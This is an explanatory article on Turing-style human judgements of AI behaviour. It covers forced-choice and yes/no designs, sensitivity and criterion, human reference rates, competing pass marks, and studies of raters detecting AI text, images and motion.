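# Binary and pairwise human judgements of AI behaviour and their limits

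## How people are asked to judge machine behaviour

Researchers can test how closely a machine's behaviour resembles a person's by showing it to people and asking them for a single choice. These people are called raters (some studies write "judges" or "interrogators"). A rater may hold a conversation, look at a picture or watch a car drive past, and then answer one short question, such as "Is this a human or a machine?", "Which of these two is the human?" or "Which of these two is better?" Researchers count the answers and report a percentage. The method requires no theory of what makes behaviour human, and it goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 proposal, now called the Turing test. The meaning of the percentage depends heavily on which question the researchers asked and which answers they allowed.

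### Turing's game

Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he wanted to replace it with a question that people could try to settle. He started from a guessing game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman, who are out of sight and known only as X and Y, and reads their typewritten replies. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. The woman tries to help, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. At the end, the interrogator must say which is the man and which is the woman. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

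The interrogator in Turing's imitation game must choose between two players and cannot answer "I cannot tell". A design in which the rater sees two behaviours and must pick one is called a forced choice. Turing compared the machine's performance with the interrogator's error rate when the players are a man and a woman. Nobody had measured that rate, and Turing named no percentage that a machine had to reach.

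Later in his paper, Turing set out "my own beliefs". He expected that in about fifty years, so around 2000, computers would play the game well enough that an average interrogator would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning. Many people have since read this forecast about the progress of computing as a pass mark, so that a machine passes if the interrogator is wrong 30 per cent of the time. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled 33 per cent of the judges at a 2014 competition, some people claimed it had passed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* objects that the percentage and the length of questioning are adjustable in the test, and that Turing fixed them only in his prediction. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) still treated 30 per cent as Turing's criterion, but proposed a stricter one, that raters should call the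 machine human as often as they call real people human.

Thirty per cent would in any case be an odd pass mark. A rater who is right 70 per cent of the time picks the person more than twice as often as the machine, so they can tell the two apart much better than chance. Turing was more cautious about a harder version of the test. In 1952 he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

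### One partner or two

Experimenters have mostly used a simpler game, with one partner at a time. In his 1950 paper, Turing compared the game without its third player to an oral examination, in which an examiner finds out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In the BBC radio discussion *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), he described a jury whose members each question a single hidden player. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he worried that jurors who feared the embarrassment of being fooled might answer "machine" every time without proper thought.

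In a two-party Turing test, the rater talks to one partner and judges it "human" or "machine". Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran this test with 500 paid participants. Some played the human partners and were told to convince the rater that they were human. The rest were raters, who each played one round in an interface that looked like a messaging app. The rater wrote first, the two sides took turns, and after five minutes the rater gave a verdict, a confidence level and a reason. The partner was a person, one of two language models (GPT-4 and GPT-3.5) or ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The researchers told the language models to act like a young person who uses slang and makes spelling mistakes, and they delayed the replies so that none arrived inhumanly fast.

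Raters called GPT-4 human in 54 per cent of games, GPT-3.5 in 50 per cent and ELIZA in 22 per cent. They called real people human in only 67 per cent, and the machines' rates are hard to interpret without this human reference rate. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human rate falls as machines improve, because raters who believe a machine could write like a person begin to suspect that real people are machines.

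The two-party form is easier to run, and its result does not depend on how human a third player seems. In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), Proudfoot objects that commentators recast a three-player game as a two-player one because the original design does not suit their reading of Turing.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) returns to the three-player format. The rater chats with a person and a machine on a split screen for five minutes, knowing that there is one of each, and then says which is the person. The usual score is the win rate, the share of trials in which the rater picks the machine as the person. GPT-4.5 reached 73 per cent when told to play a human character. In the two-party format, a generous rater can call everybody human. The three-player format prevents this because the rater must choose between the two, but it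 also means that the machine can win because its human competitor is dull or careless.

The conventional five-minute limit owes much to Turing's forecast, though he set no time limit for the game itself. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could and found that participants needed more than five minutes to decide. Only one participant mistook the language model for the human. The researchers suspect that short limits explain some of the machines' earlier successes.

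### Beyond conversation, and why anyone measures this

Raters can make a forced choice or a yes/no judgement about anything they can observe, and the format has spread well beyond chat. In *The Challenge of Believability in Video Games*, Tencé, Buche and colleagues (2010) count a computer-controlled character as believable if it gives the illusion that a player controls it, and they note that raters can judge it as fellow players or as spectators. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) lists a Graphics Turing Test, in which viewers try to tell a computer-generated world from the view of a real camera. In robotics, raters watch a robot move, or share a task with it, and say whether a person or a program is controlling it. In driving research, passengers or viewers of a recorded journey say whether a human or a computer was driving. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review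 of studies in which people try to detect AI-generated text, images and voices, covers material as varied as poems and radiology reports on the lower spine.

Few of these researchers want to know whether the machine thinks. Some are worried about deception, and for them a high score is a bad sign. People who meet strangers online need to know whether they are talking to a person, and Bergen, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, points to people who would like to use bots to persuade others to share their social security numbers.

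Some AI systems are meant to behave like humans. A bot that fills in for a missing player in a game needs to play like a person, and an engineer who tests a vehicle in simulation needs simulated pedestrians and drivers that behave like real ones, including their mistakes.

Real vehicles and robots raise a slightly different concern, because other people have to predict what they will do. A driver at a junction guesses what an approaching car will do from long experience of human drivers, and a car that brakes where no person would may be hit from behind. Human-likeness is useful here because it tends to make a machine predictable, but a machine such as a lift can be predictable without being human-like.

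### Which is human, and which is better?

Suppose a rater reads two essays on the same subject. One is orderly and free of errors. The other misspells a name and spends too long on a point the writer evidently cares about. The rater may well pick the first if asked which is better, but may pick the second if asked which one a person wrote, because the first is too good. Both answers are sensible, yet whichever essay the machine wrote, it does well on one question and badly on the other.

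Raters may be asked an identification question ("Which of these comes from a human?") or a preference question ("Which of these is better?"). Studies report a win rate for both, so the figure means little unless the reader knows which question the raters answered.

Turing had noticed that a machine might need to give worse answers to pass as human. He expected critics to say that an interrogator could expose the machine with a few sums, because of its "deadly accuracy", and he replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. One of his specimen answers seems to include such a mistake. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the respondent takes about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is a hundred too low.

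Bergen says that the language models in the three-party games won because they made mistakes as a person would, not because they showed how much they knew. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed raters pairs of short written answers to the same story, one by a person and one by a language model, and measured which features of the text revealed the source. With GPT-5, the newer of their two models, typing errors were among the more telling signs of a human writer. A developer who removes every typing error may therefore do better on the preference question but worse on the identification question.

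### Chance level, sensitivity and criterion

The chance level is the score that blind guessing gives. With two options it is 50 per cent, and the next section explains why a perfect imitation ends up at the same figure in a forced choice. The chance level needs more care in a yes/no design, because people who guess do not always say yes and no equally often.

A rater who calls everyone human gives any machine a perfect score, even ELIZA. With no skill at all, this rater is right half of the time if half of the partners are machines, and 80 per cent of the time if only two in ten are. The problem shows up in the human reference rate, because the rater also calls 100 per cent of the people human.

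Psychologists split a rater's performance into two measures, sensitivity and criterion. They assume that each partner seems more or less human to the rater, and that this impression varies from one partner to the next. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions left by people and by machines, in units of the spread of the impressions. If it is zero, the rater cannot tell people from machines. The criterion, written c, describes where the rater draws the line between the two answers, and so how strongly the rater leans towards one of them regardless of the partner.

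Both come from two proportions. Let H be the share of machines that the rater calls machines, and F the share of people that the rater wrongly calls machines. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve (50 per cent becomes 0, and 84 per cent becomes about 1). A positive c is a leaning towards "human". For the rater who calls everyone human, H and F are both zero, and z of zero is infinite, so researchers usually make a small correction. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) adds half a response to each count and one to each total. With ten machines and ten people, both proportions become 0.5/11, or about 0.05. Sensitivity is then exactly zero and the criterion is about +1.7. Turing's embarrassed juror, who always answers "machine", also has a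 sensitivity of zero, with a criterion of −1.7.

The same arithmetic, applied to the two-party results above with the raters pooled, gives a d′ of about 1.2 for ELIZA and 0.3 for GPT-4. The raters could still tell GPT-4 from real people slightly better than chance, which the 54 per cent figure alone does not show.

Real raters often favour one answer, though not always. Participants in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) tended to call content human-made, especially social media posts. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), people sorted 18 videos into AI-generated and human-made. Their average criterion was close to zero (0.02), so they had no strong preference overall for either answer. They were not very good at the task, with an average sensitivity of 0.66 and 62 per cent of answers correct.

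The distinction matters most when researchers try to improve raters. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a training session with 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones, which might have taught the analysts only to say "AI" more often. But their sensitivity rose by 0.36, while their criterion changed by a small amount that could have been due to chance, so they had probably learnt to tell the two kinds of image apart.

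A forced choice removes bias towards the label "human" or "machine", because the rater has to use each label once, but the rater may still favour an answer's position. Zhao and colleagues also used language models as judges, and GPT-4 tended to pick whichever answer came first. The wording of the question can matter too. In the same study, people's sensitivity was 0.77 when they were asked which of two answers came from GPT-5, but only 0.27 when they were asked which came from the human. Each pair had one answer of each kind, so the two questions were equivalent.

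## Why a perfect imitation scores no better than chance

Suppose a machine behaves exactly as people do, with the same mistakes and the same variety from one conversation to the next. A rater who has to say which of two partners is the person cannot tell them apart, because anything one partner does could just as easily have come from the other. The rater will therefore pick the machine about half the time, so a perfect imitation has a win rate of 50 per cent in a forced choice, the same as random guessing.

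Any rater, whether experienced, careless or mistaken about how machines write, will average 50 per cent against a perfect imitation, provided that the researchers decide at random which partner appears on the left. The human partner cannot help the rater do better. Turing noticed this in his game with a man and a woman, where the woman may tell the interrogator not to listen to the man, but the man can say the same about her.

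A perfect imitation in this sense does everything that the people in the experiment do, and equally often, but it need not copy any particular person. If one person in five answers a question about the weather with a joke, the machine must also answer it with a joke one time in five.

### How the win rate depends on the remaining difference

A simple model shows how imperfect machines score. Like the sensitivity measure d′, it assumes that partners vary in how human they seem to the rater. Let X be how human the human partner seems, and Y how human the machine seems. Each follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 1, and the average of X is higher than the average of Y by Δ ("delta"). The rater picks whichever partner seems more human.

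The machine wins when Y is greater than X, which means that Y − X is above zero. The difference between two independent normal quantities is also normal. Its average here is −Δ. Its variance, the square of the spread, is 1 + 1 = 2, so its spread is √2. The chance that the difference comes out above zero is then

win rate = Φ(−Δ/√2),

where Φ ("phi") is the reverse of the function z and turns a distance from the middle of the bell curve back into a proportion. Φ(0) is 50 per cent. In this model Δ is the same thing as d′.

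| Human's lead (Δ) | Rater is right | Machine's win rate | Points below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 8% | 42 |
| 1 | 76% | 24% | 26 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 36% | 14 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 44% | 6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Reducing the human's lead from 2 to 1 raises the AI's win rate by 16 points. Halving the lead again adds 12 points, and removing the rest adds only 14 more. Once the lead is down to 0.2, halving it adds less than three points. Good imitations therefore all have win rates in a narrow range just below 50 per cent, and they will be hard to tell apart in a small experiment.

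The scores of crude imitations are also crowded together. A lead of 4 gives a win rate of 0.2 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 1.7 per cent, so a developer could make a very bad machine much better and barely change its score. Doubling the win rate turns it into a grade from 0 to 1, but the grades at either end are still crowded together.

### The best possible rater

The limit of 50 per cent does not depend on bell curves. Suppose that 30 per cent of people's answers contain a typing error, that only 10 per cent of a machine's answers do, and that the answers are otherwise alike. If only one answer in a pair has an error, a sensible rater picks it as the human one, and otherwise guesses. Only the human's answer has an error in 27 per cent of pairs (0.3 × 0.9), and only the machine's does in 7 per cent (0.1 × 0.7). The rater guesses in the other 66 per cent and gets half of those right. In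 total, the rater is right in 27 + 33 = 60 per cent of pairs.

Statisticians describe a rater's ability with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of people the rater accepts as human against the share of machines accepted as human, at every level of strictness. The strictest rater accepts nobody, the most lenient accepts everybody, and one who insists on a typing error accepts 30 per cent of the people and 10 per cent of the machines. The area under straight lines joining these three points is 0.60, which matches the 60 per cent accuracy in the forced choice. The two figures always agree because the area under an ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen human seems more human than a randomly chosen machine, with ties settled by a coin toss.

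The best possible rater knows how often people and the machine produce every kind of behaviour, and ranks each behaviour by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a person is to produce it than the machine. In the example, a typing error has a ratio of 3 and an answer without one has a ratio of about 0.8. No other ranking gives a higher ROC curve. This curve never drops below the diagonal, the line on which the rater accepts people and machines equally often, so the area under it is never less than one half. More simply, any rater can be right half of the time by tossing a coin, so the best possible rater cannot do worse.

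With the best possible rater, a machine therefore wins at most 50 per cent of forced choices on average. It reaches 50 per cent only if its behaviour matches that of the people.

### Is 50 per cent really the maximum?

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that, by the logic of the test, a machine should never outperform a human. They conclude that its best score is 50 per cent and that anything higher means the researchers did not run the experiment correctly.

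Their rule holds only if each pair contains one person and one machine in random order, and the rater has to pick exactly one, wants to be right, and interprets the evidence correctly. Researchers can set up the pairs and the choice, and they can pay raters for right answers. The last condition is the weak one, because researchers cannot make raters interpret the evidence correctly.

A rater in the typing example might believe that people check their messages and that errors come from machines. Whenever only one answer has an error, this rater takes that answer for the machine's. The rater is then right in only 7 + 33 = 40 per cent of pairs, and the machine wins the other 60 per cent without being any more like a person. A rater who ignored typing errors would be right in 50 per cent. Missing the evidence therefore moves the machine's win rate towards 50 per cent, but misreading it can push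 the rate above 50 per cent, as must have happened when GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games.

Raters in a conversation also have to obtain evidence by asking good questions, and many do not. In their two-party experiment of 2024, Jones and Bergen found that 36 per cent of raters made small talk, while only 13 per cent tested the partner's knowledge or reasoning. Raters were right in 78 per cent of the games in which they asked about logic or mathematics, compared with roughly 60 per cent of all games. The researchers did not assign questions at random, so better raters may have chosen better questions. Even so, these raters were probably less accurate than the best possible rater would have been.

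Rahimov and colleagues tried to bring raters closer to that ideal. They instructed a small language model (Llama 3.2 1B) to pose as a person and tested it in two ways. Some raters had a single two-minute chat with it, and 18 out of 41 (44 per cent) identified it as a machine. Others chatted for five minutes with the model and a person in separate windows. These raters first had to pass a short quiz on the instructions, and both the rater and the human partner earned a bonus if the rater was right. In this group, 22 out of 31 (71 per cent) identified the machine.

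The same model's score fell from 56 per cent to 29 per cent. The longer chat, the quiz, the bonus and the second window were all introduced together, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. The two scores also measure different things. Everyone with a single chat was talking to the machine, and Rahimov and colleagues did not check how often such raters would have called a real person human, so some of the 56 per cent may come from a general tendency to answer "human".

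### The human reference rate

In a yes/no design, the score can exceed 50 per cent because the rater judges one partner at a time and may call all of them human. The same raters would call a perfect imitation human as often as they call real people human, so its score would equal the human reference rate. The best possible rater never calls machines human more often than people, so this rate is the highest expected score for a machine against that rater.

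The human reference rate depends on how suspicious the raters are, in other words on their criterion. Wherever they draw the line between "human" and "machine", the model with bell curves gives

Δ = z(share of people called human) − z(share of machines called human).

If a machine's Δ is 0.34, trusting raters who call 90 per cent of real people human will call the machine human 83 per cent of the time. Raters who call 67 per cent of people human will call it human 54 per cent of the time, and suspicious raters who call only half of people human will do so 37 per cent of the time. The machine behaves the same way in all three cases, but its score falls from well above 50 per cent to well below it.

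The middle case is GPT-4 in Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment, in which about 100 raters met each kind of partner. The two percentages give

d′ = z(0.67) − z(0.54) = 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34.

Jones and Bergen compared GPT-4's 54 per cent with 50 per cent. The difference was well within what chance could produce, as the plausible range for its true rate ran from 44 to 63 per cent. They concluded that people were no better than chance at identifying GPT-4, and called their paper *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. But they also compared GPT-4 with the real people, and that difference was statistically significant. If raters could not tell GPT-4 from a person, a difference this large would turn up in only about one experiment in sixty.

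Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Raters who met GPT-4 were right 46 per cent of the time, and raters who met a person were right 67 per cent of the time. With equal numbers of each, the overall accuracy is about 56 per cent, so raters could tell GPT-4 from people, although not very well. The paper's title overstates the result, because a machine can be "at chance", with half of its raters calling it human, and still seem less human than people do.

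GPT-4's 54 per cent was below the relevant limit for this yes/no experiment, which was 67 per cent. Rahimov and colleagues hold that the score is itself a sign of a faulty experiment because it exceeds 50 per cent, but that limit applies to forced choices.

The model also roughly predicts how GPT-4 would have done in a forced choice against the same people. GPT-4's d′ of 0.34 corresponds to a win rate of about 41 per cent, and ELIZA's d′ of 1.2 corresponds to about 20 per cent. Jones and Bergen later included ELIZA in their three-party test, and according to Rahimov and colleagues, 76 per cent of raters there identified it correctly. That gives ELIZA a win rate of 24 per cent, which is quite close to the prediction given that the two experiments had different raters.

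The 0.34 is a rough figure. Each rater met only one partner, so the calculation mixes trusting raters with suspicious ones, which tends to make d′ smaller than it is for a typical rater. Raters' expectations may also have affected their answers. Only a quarter of the partners were people, but the instructions said only that the partner would be a human or an AI, and raters answered "human" in about 48 per cent of all games. Had they known the true odds, they would probably have answered "human" less often for every kind of partner, and the rate for GPT-4 might have fallen below 50 per cent.

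The raters' comments suggest why real people did so badly. One rater was completely certain that a person was an AI because the replies were slow and the person would not say where they grew up. Another was just as certain that GPT-4 was human because it seemed to have needed time to look up Addis Ababa. Confident raters were more often right about ELIZA but more often wrong about real people.

Related experiments have found similar human reference rates, while the machines have improved. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* reports 66 per cent for people and 49.7 per cent for the best version of GPT-4, a d′ of about 0.4. When Jones and Bergen repeated the 2024 experiment with undergraduates and a newer model, GPT-4o, the students called the machine human in 77 per cent of games and called people human in 71 per cent. The machine slightly exceeded the human reference rate, giving a d′ of about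 −0.2. The published version of the paper is also more cautious, calling the results the first robust demonstration that a machine passes a two-player Turing test, but only "on some interpretations".

A score can also look better than it is if it is read without the human reference rate. In a virtual-reality mirror game, two players try to move together. *A dual recurrent neural network model of human-like motion for artificial agents* (2025) reports that players took an artificial partner for a human in 26.9 per cent of trials, and concludes that people cannot reliably distinguish the two. But players took a human partner for an artificial one in only 25.8 per cent of trials, so the human reference rate was about 74 per cent. Players were right in roughly three trials out of four, which gives a d′ of about 1.3, close to the value for ELIZA.

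### When real people seem half robotic

People can also score so low that the answer "human" means almost nothing. In *For Motion Assistance Humans Prefer to Rely on a Robot*, Ivanova, Carboni and colleagues (2020) asked 44 adults to follow a moving target by bending one wrist. Each held a motorised handle that pulled on the wrist as if a spring connected it to a partner.

The pull could come from three sources. One was "trajectory guidance", in which the handle drew the wrist along the target's path, as robots for physical training usually do. Another was a human partner, who sat behind a curtain and was trying to follow the same target. The third was a "robot partner", a program that reacted to the participant's movements and was adjusted to their level of skill. After each 30-second trial, participants rated the interaction on a scale from −2 (robot) to +2 (human). They could clearly feel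 a partner only when the connection was fairly stiff, so the researchers analysed the ratings from those trials.

Participants recognised trajectory guidance as robotic, with a typical rating of −2. But their ratings of real human partners were spread almost evenly between the robot and human sides of the scale. Ratings of the robot partner had nearly the same spread and did not differ significantly from those of human partners. The researchers suggest that no partner seemed clearly human because participants always felt their partner through a machine. They also cite an earlier experiment with a handshaking robot, in which a human partner had not seemed clearly human either.

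A perfect imitation of a person would have been rated in the middle of the scale, as the real people were. If passing had required most participants to answer "human", the human partners would have failed along with the robot. Ivanova and colleagues instead used the human partners' ratings as the standard, and concluded that the robot had passed a "haptic" (touch-based) Turing test.

The participants did notice differences between the robot partner and a person, but their answers to the human-or-robot question did not show this. On scales from −2 to +2, they typically rated the robot partner +1 for predictability and human partners −1. They also found the robot partner more helpful. They preferred trajectory guidance most, then the robot partner, then human partners, although the difference between the first two was not statistically clear. They liked the source that seemed most robotic best,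 so a designer would have drawn opposite conclusions from the identification question and the preference question.

### What counts as a pass?

Researchers have used at least four pass marks, and the same data can pass one and fail another. The table applies three of them to the yes/no results, using the reported percentages and ignoring statistical uncertainty. It also includes an experiment from *AI-Driven Agents with Prompts Designed for High Agreeableness* (León-Domínguez, Flores-Flores and colleagues, 2024), in which 102 Mexican students talked to three versions of GPT-4o with different personalities and called the most agreeable one, Camila, human 64 per cent of the time.

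| Machine | Called human | Real people called human | 30 per cent mark | 50 per cent mark | Human reference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 22% | 67% | fails | fails | fails |
| Mirror-game partner | 27% | 74% | fails | fails | fails |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 67% | passes | passes | fails |
| GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | passes | passes | fails |
| Camila (GPT-4o) | 64% | not measured | passes | passes | unknown |
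| GPT-4o with undergraduates | 77% | 71% | passes | passes | passes |

León-Domínguez and colleagues used a pass mark of 30 per cent, which they describe as Turing's threshold. This is very lenient. Even ELIZA might reach it, since its true rate in the 2024 experiment could plausibly have been anywhere from 15 to 31 per cent. The threshold also comes from a different design. Turing's forecast was about an interrogator who has to choose between two players, and a 30 per cent win rate for the machine in that game corresponds to a d′ of about 0.74. In a yes/no design, an equally good imitation would score about 38 per cent with raters who call 67 per cent of people human.

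Jones and Bergen prefer a pass mark of 50 per cent, because it means that raters identify the machine no better than chance. They also required ELIZA to score clearly below 50 per cent, to show that their raters could recognise a machine. Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, notes that later interpreters of Turing moved from his 70 per cent forecast to an even split between human and machine. The 50 per cent mark suits a forced choice, where a perfect imitation scores 50 per cent on average. It has no such justification in a yes/no design, where the score of a perfect imitation depends on how suspicious the raters are. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some accounts require interrogators to mistake the machine for the person more often than they would by guessing, a test that a perfect imitation could pass in a forced choice only by luck.

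The human reference rate avoids this problem, and it is the most sensible benchmark for a yes/no design. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the 2024 result, describing GPT-4 as at chance but below the "human threshold" of 67 per cent. To use this benchmark, researchers have to get the same kind of raters to judge real people under the same conditions. León-Domínguez and colleagues had no human partners, so they compared Camila's 64 per cent with the 66 and 67 per cent from Jones and Bergen's experiments. That comparison makes Camila look almost perfectly human, with a d′ of about 0.1. If the Mexican students would have called 90 per cent of real people human, the true d′ would be about 0.9, and Camila would have been fairly easy to tell from a person. The available data do not show which figure is closer to the truth.

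The fourth mark comes from Turing's own comparison of the test with a game in which a man tries to pass as a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in an introduction to Turing's paper, uses this comparison to score the test. Researchers must first find out how often a man passes as a woman, and the machine must then pass as a human at least as often.

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues put Copeland's reading into practice in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (2025), running 37 games of each kind without a time limit. Interrogators correctly identified the man in 16 games (43 per cent), so the men succeeded in 57 per cent. GPT-4-Turbo clearly failed, succeeding in only one of its 37 games. The instruction to answer in formal language may have contributed to this. Jones and Bergen had instead asked for slang and careless spelling. Interrogators took 24 minutes on average to decide between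 a man and a woman, but only 14 to decide between a human and the machine.

Taken literally, these results would set the pass mark at 57 per cent, which is more than a perfect imitation can expect to score. But with so few games, 43 per cent is not significantly different from 50, and Temtsin and colleagues suggest that later experiments could skip the man-woman games and use the chance level instead. Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment did not include these games and gave interrogators only one partner at a time, so Copeland's rule does not apply to it directly. GPT-4's estimated win rate of 41 per cent would fall short of both 50 and 57 per cent.

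Copeland's reading stays close to what Turing wrote, but it makes the pass mark depend on how well men can imitate women. If interrogators identified the man in nine games out of ten, a machine could pass even if they also identified it in nine out of ten.

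## What a score at chance does and does not show

Two hypothetical machines each compete with a person in a forced choice. The first is an exact statistical copy of people, like the perfect imitation in the previous section. The second is the same except that every message it sends has an even number of words, whereas people's messages do only about half the time. Raters do not count words, so they pick each machine as the human in 50 per cent of trials.

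Suppose the raters learn about the flaw. After one message from each partner, the person's message has an odd number of words half the time, which tells the rater which partner is human. Otherwise the rater has to guess, and so is right in 50 + 25 = 75 per cent of trials. After ten messages from each, the rater has to guess only if all ten of the person's messages have an even number of words, a chance of 1 in 1,024. The second machine's win rate drops from 50 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, although the machine has not changed. Nothing anyone could tell the raters would lower the first machine's score.

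A score of 50 per cent can mean that the two sources do not differ, or that they differ and the raters miss it. Proving that a difference exists is much easier than proving that it does not, because one judge who reliably tells the sources apart is enough. The failure of a thousand raters shows only that those raters did not find a difference.

Raters can also average 50 per cent by doing better than chance on some kinds of pairs and worse than chance on others. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reused 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's three-party tests, in which the raters had correctly identified the human 54.6 per cent of the time, close to chance. They were right in 68.5 per cent of pairs when the machine had no character to play, and in 39.9 per cent when its instructions described an introverted student who liked internet culture.

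Hager and colleagues then gave the same transcripts to machine judges. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, picked the human in 89.4 per cent of pairs, and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 77.9 per cent. The conversations therefore contained much more evidence than the raters used. The machine judges may have had an advantage, because the best of them were newer than the chatbots they judged and could have been trained on similar text. But GPTZero was right in only 59 per cent of the pairs with ELIZA, which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised every time.

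### Encoding, readout and meta-readout

Zhao and colleagues tested whether raters fail because the evidence is missing or because they do not use it. They distinguish three levels: encoding (the information about the source that the text contains), readout (the rater's use of that information), and meta-readout (the rater's ability to say which features guided the choice).

The texts were answers to the Strange Stories test, which presents short scenes involving deception, irony or misunderstanding and asks about a character's thoughts or actions. The researchers kept only correct answers, so that faulty reasoning could not give the source away. They matched human answers with GPT-4 answers in 119 pairs and with GPT-5 answers in another 120. The 3,824 human raters each judged one pair. Half had to find the human's answer and half the AI's.

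To measure encoding, Zhao and colleagues described every answer by twelve features, including its length, typing errors, punctuation, repetition and conversational tone. They fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that gives each feature a weight and predicts which answer in a pair came from the human. Its accuracy was 0.983 for GPT-4 and 0.925 for GPT-5. GPT-5's answers were closer to people's than GPT-4's were, but still easy to distinguish from them statistically. These figures are minimum estimates of how well the answers can be told apart, since the answers may have differed in ways that the twelve features do not capture.

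The raters did much worse, especially against GPT-5. The table shows their sensitivity (d′) next to that of language models doing the same task. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each judged the pairs that contained their own answers.

| Judge | Question | d′ with GPT-4's answers | d′ with GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Which is the AI's? | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People | Which is the human's? | 1.10 | 0.27 |
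| Language model | Which is the AI's? | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| Language model | Which is the human's? | −1.11 | 2.01 |

A d′ of 0.77 here means that raters were right about two-thirds of the time, and a d′ of 0.27 means about 56 per cent of the time. (For the same accuracy, the researchers' method gives a d′ about 1.4 times as large as Δ in the previous section.) GPT-5's scores as a judge are close to the maximum, which is about 2.56. Even a judge who was never wrong would get only that score, because each d′ is an average over pairs, each pair was judged only four times in each order, and the usual correction for perfect scores was applied.

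Raters' choices suggest why they missed so much. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and raters correctly treated length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers no longer differed much in length, but raters still relied on it. They made little use of dense punctuation and a lack of typing errors, which had become better clues. Their sensitivity probably fell both because GPT-5's answers were more like people's and because their main clue was out of date. The experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

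Raters who used chatbots at least a few times a week did better at finding GPT-5's answers. They had stopped relying on length and paid attention to punctuation and typing errors instead. They had no such advantage when looking for the human's answer.

To assess meta-readout, the researchers compared the reasons raters gave with the features that predicted their choices. People's explanations matched their choices moderately well. GPT-5 mostly named features it did use, but often got their direction wrong. For example, it described greater detail as a sign of AI, while its choices treated detail as a sign of a human. A judge can therefore be very accurate and still give a misleading account of how it decided, so researchers cannot rely on explanations alone to learn which evidence a text contains.

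### Why the wording of the question matters

The two questions are equivalent and the raters saw the same texts, so the drop from 0.77 to 0.27 must come from readout.

When raters looked for the AI's answer, they mostly relied on informative features and interpreted them correctly. They scored 0.62 on Zhao and colleagues' scale, which runs from −1 (every clue read backwards) to 1 (a perfect match with the best weights). When they looked for the human's answer, they scored only 0.35. The experiment did not test why, but people may look for positive signs of whatever they have been asked to find, and have a clearer idea of what AI writing looks like than of what makes writing human.

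GPT-4 shows the same problem in an extreme form. As a judge, it tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked to find the AI or the human. Length was the most useful clue in the text, but since the longer answer usually came from the AI, GPT-4 did fairly well at finding the AI and far worse than chance at finding the human.

A researcher who had asked only "Which is the human's?" about GPT-5 could easily have reported that people were barely better than chance. Three-party Turing tests normally use that wording. It may not have the same effect in a live conversation, but researchers who get a score close to 50 per cent could ask the question the other way round before concluding that there is no difference to notice.

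### Six tasks in language and vision

Raters also miss evidence in material other than short written answers. For *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2025), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected 36,499 responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems in six tasks. The three language tasks were captioning a picture, answering a cue word with an associated word, and holding a conversation. The three vision tasks were naming the main colour of a picture, naming three objects in it, and moving the eyes across it. The researchers ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human raters and 10 machine judges. In the main tests, the judge classified a single response as coming from a human or a machine.

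Most of the machine judges were simple classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones into groups. The last two columns of the table average the accuracy for human responses and the accuracy for machine responses, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Task | Raters right about humans | Raters right about machines | Raters' average | Classifiers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
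| Captions | 67% | 46% | 57% | 78% |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 53% | much higher than raters' |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% | 66% |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% | lower than raters' |
| Objects | 53% | 63% | 58% | 81% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 57% | 80% |

The raters scored close to chance in every task, while the classifiers did better in five of the six. In the conversation task, the classifiers did better even though they were given only single sentences and the raters could read the whole exchange.

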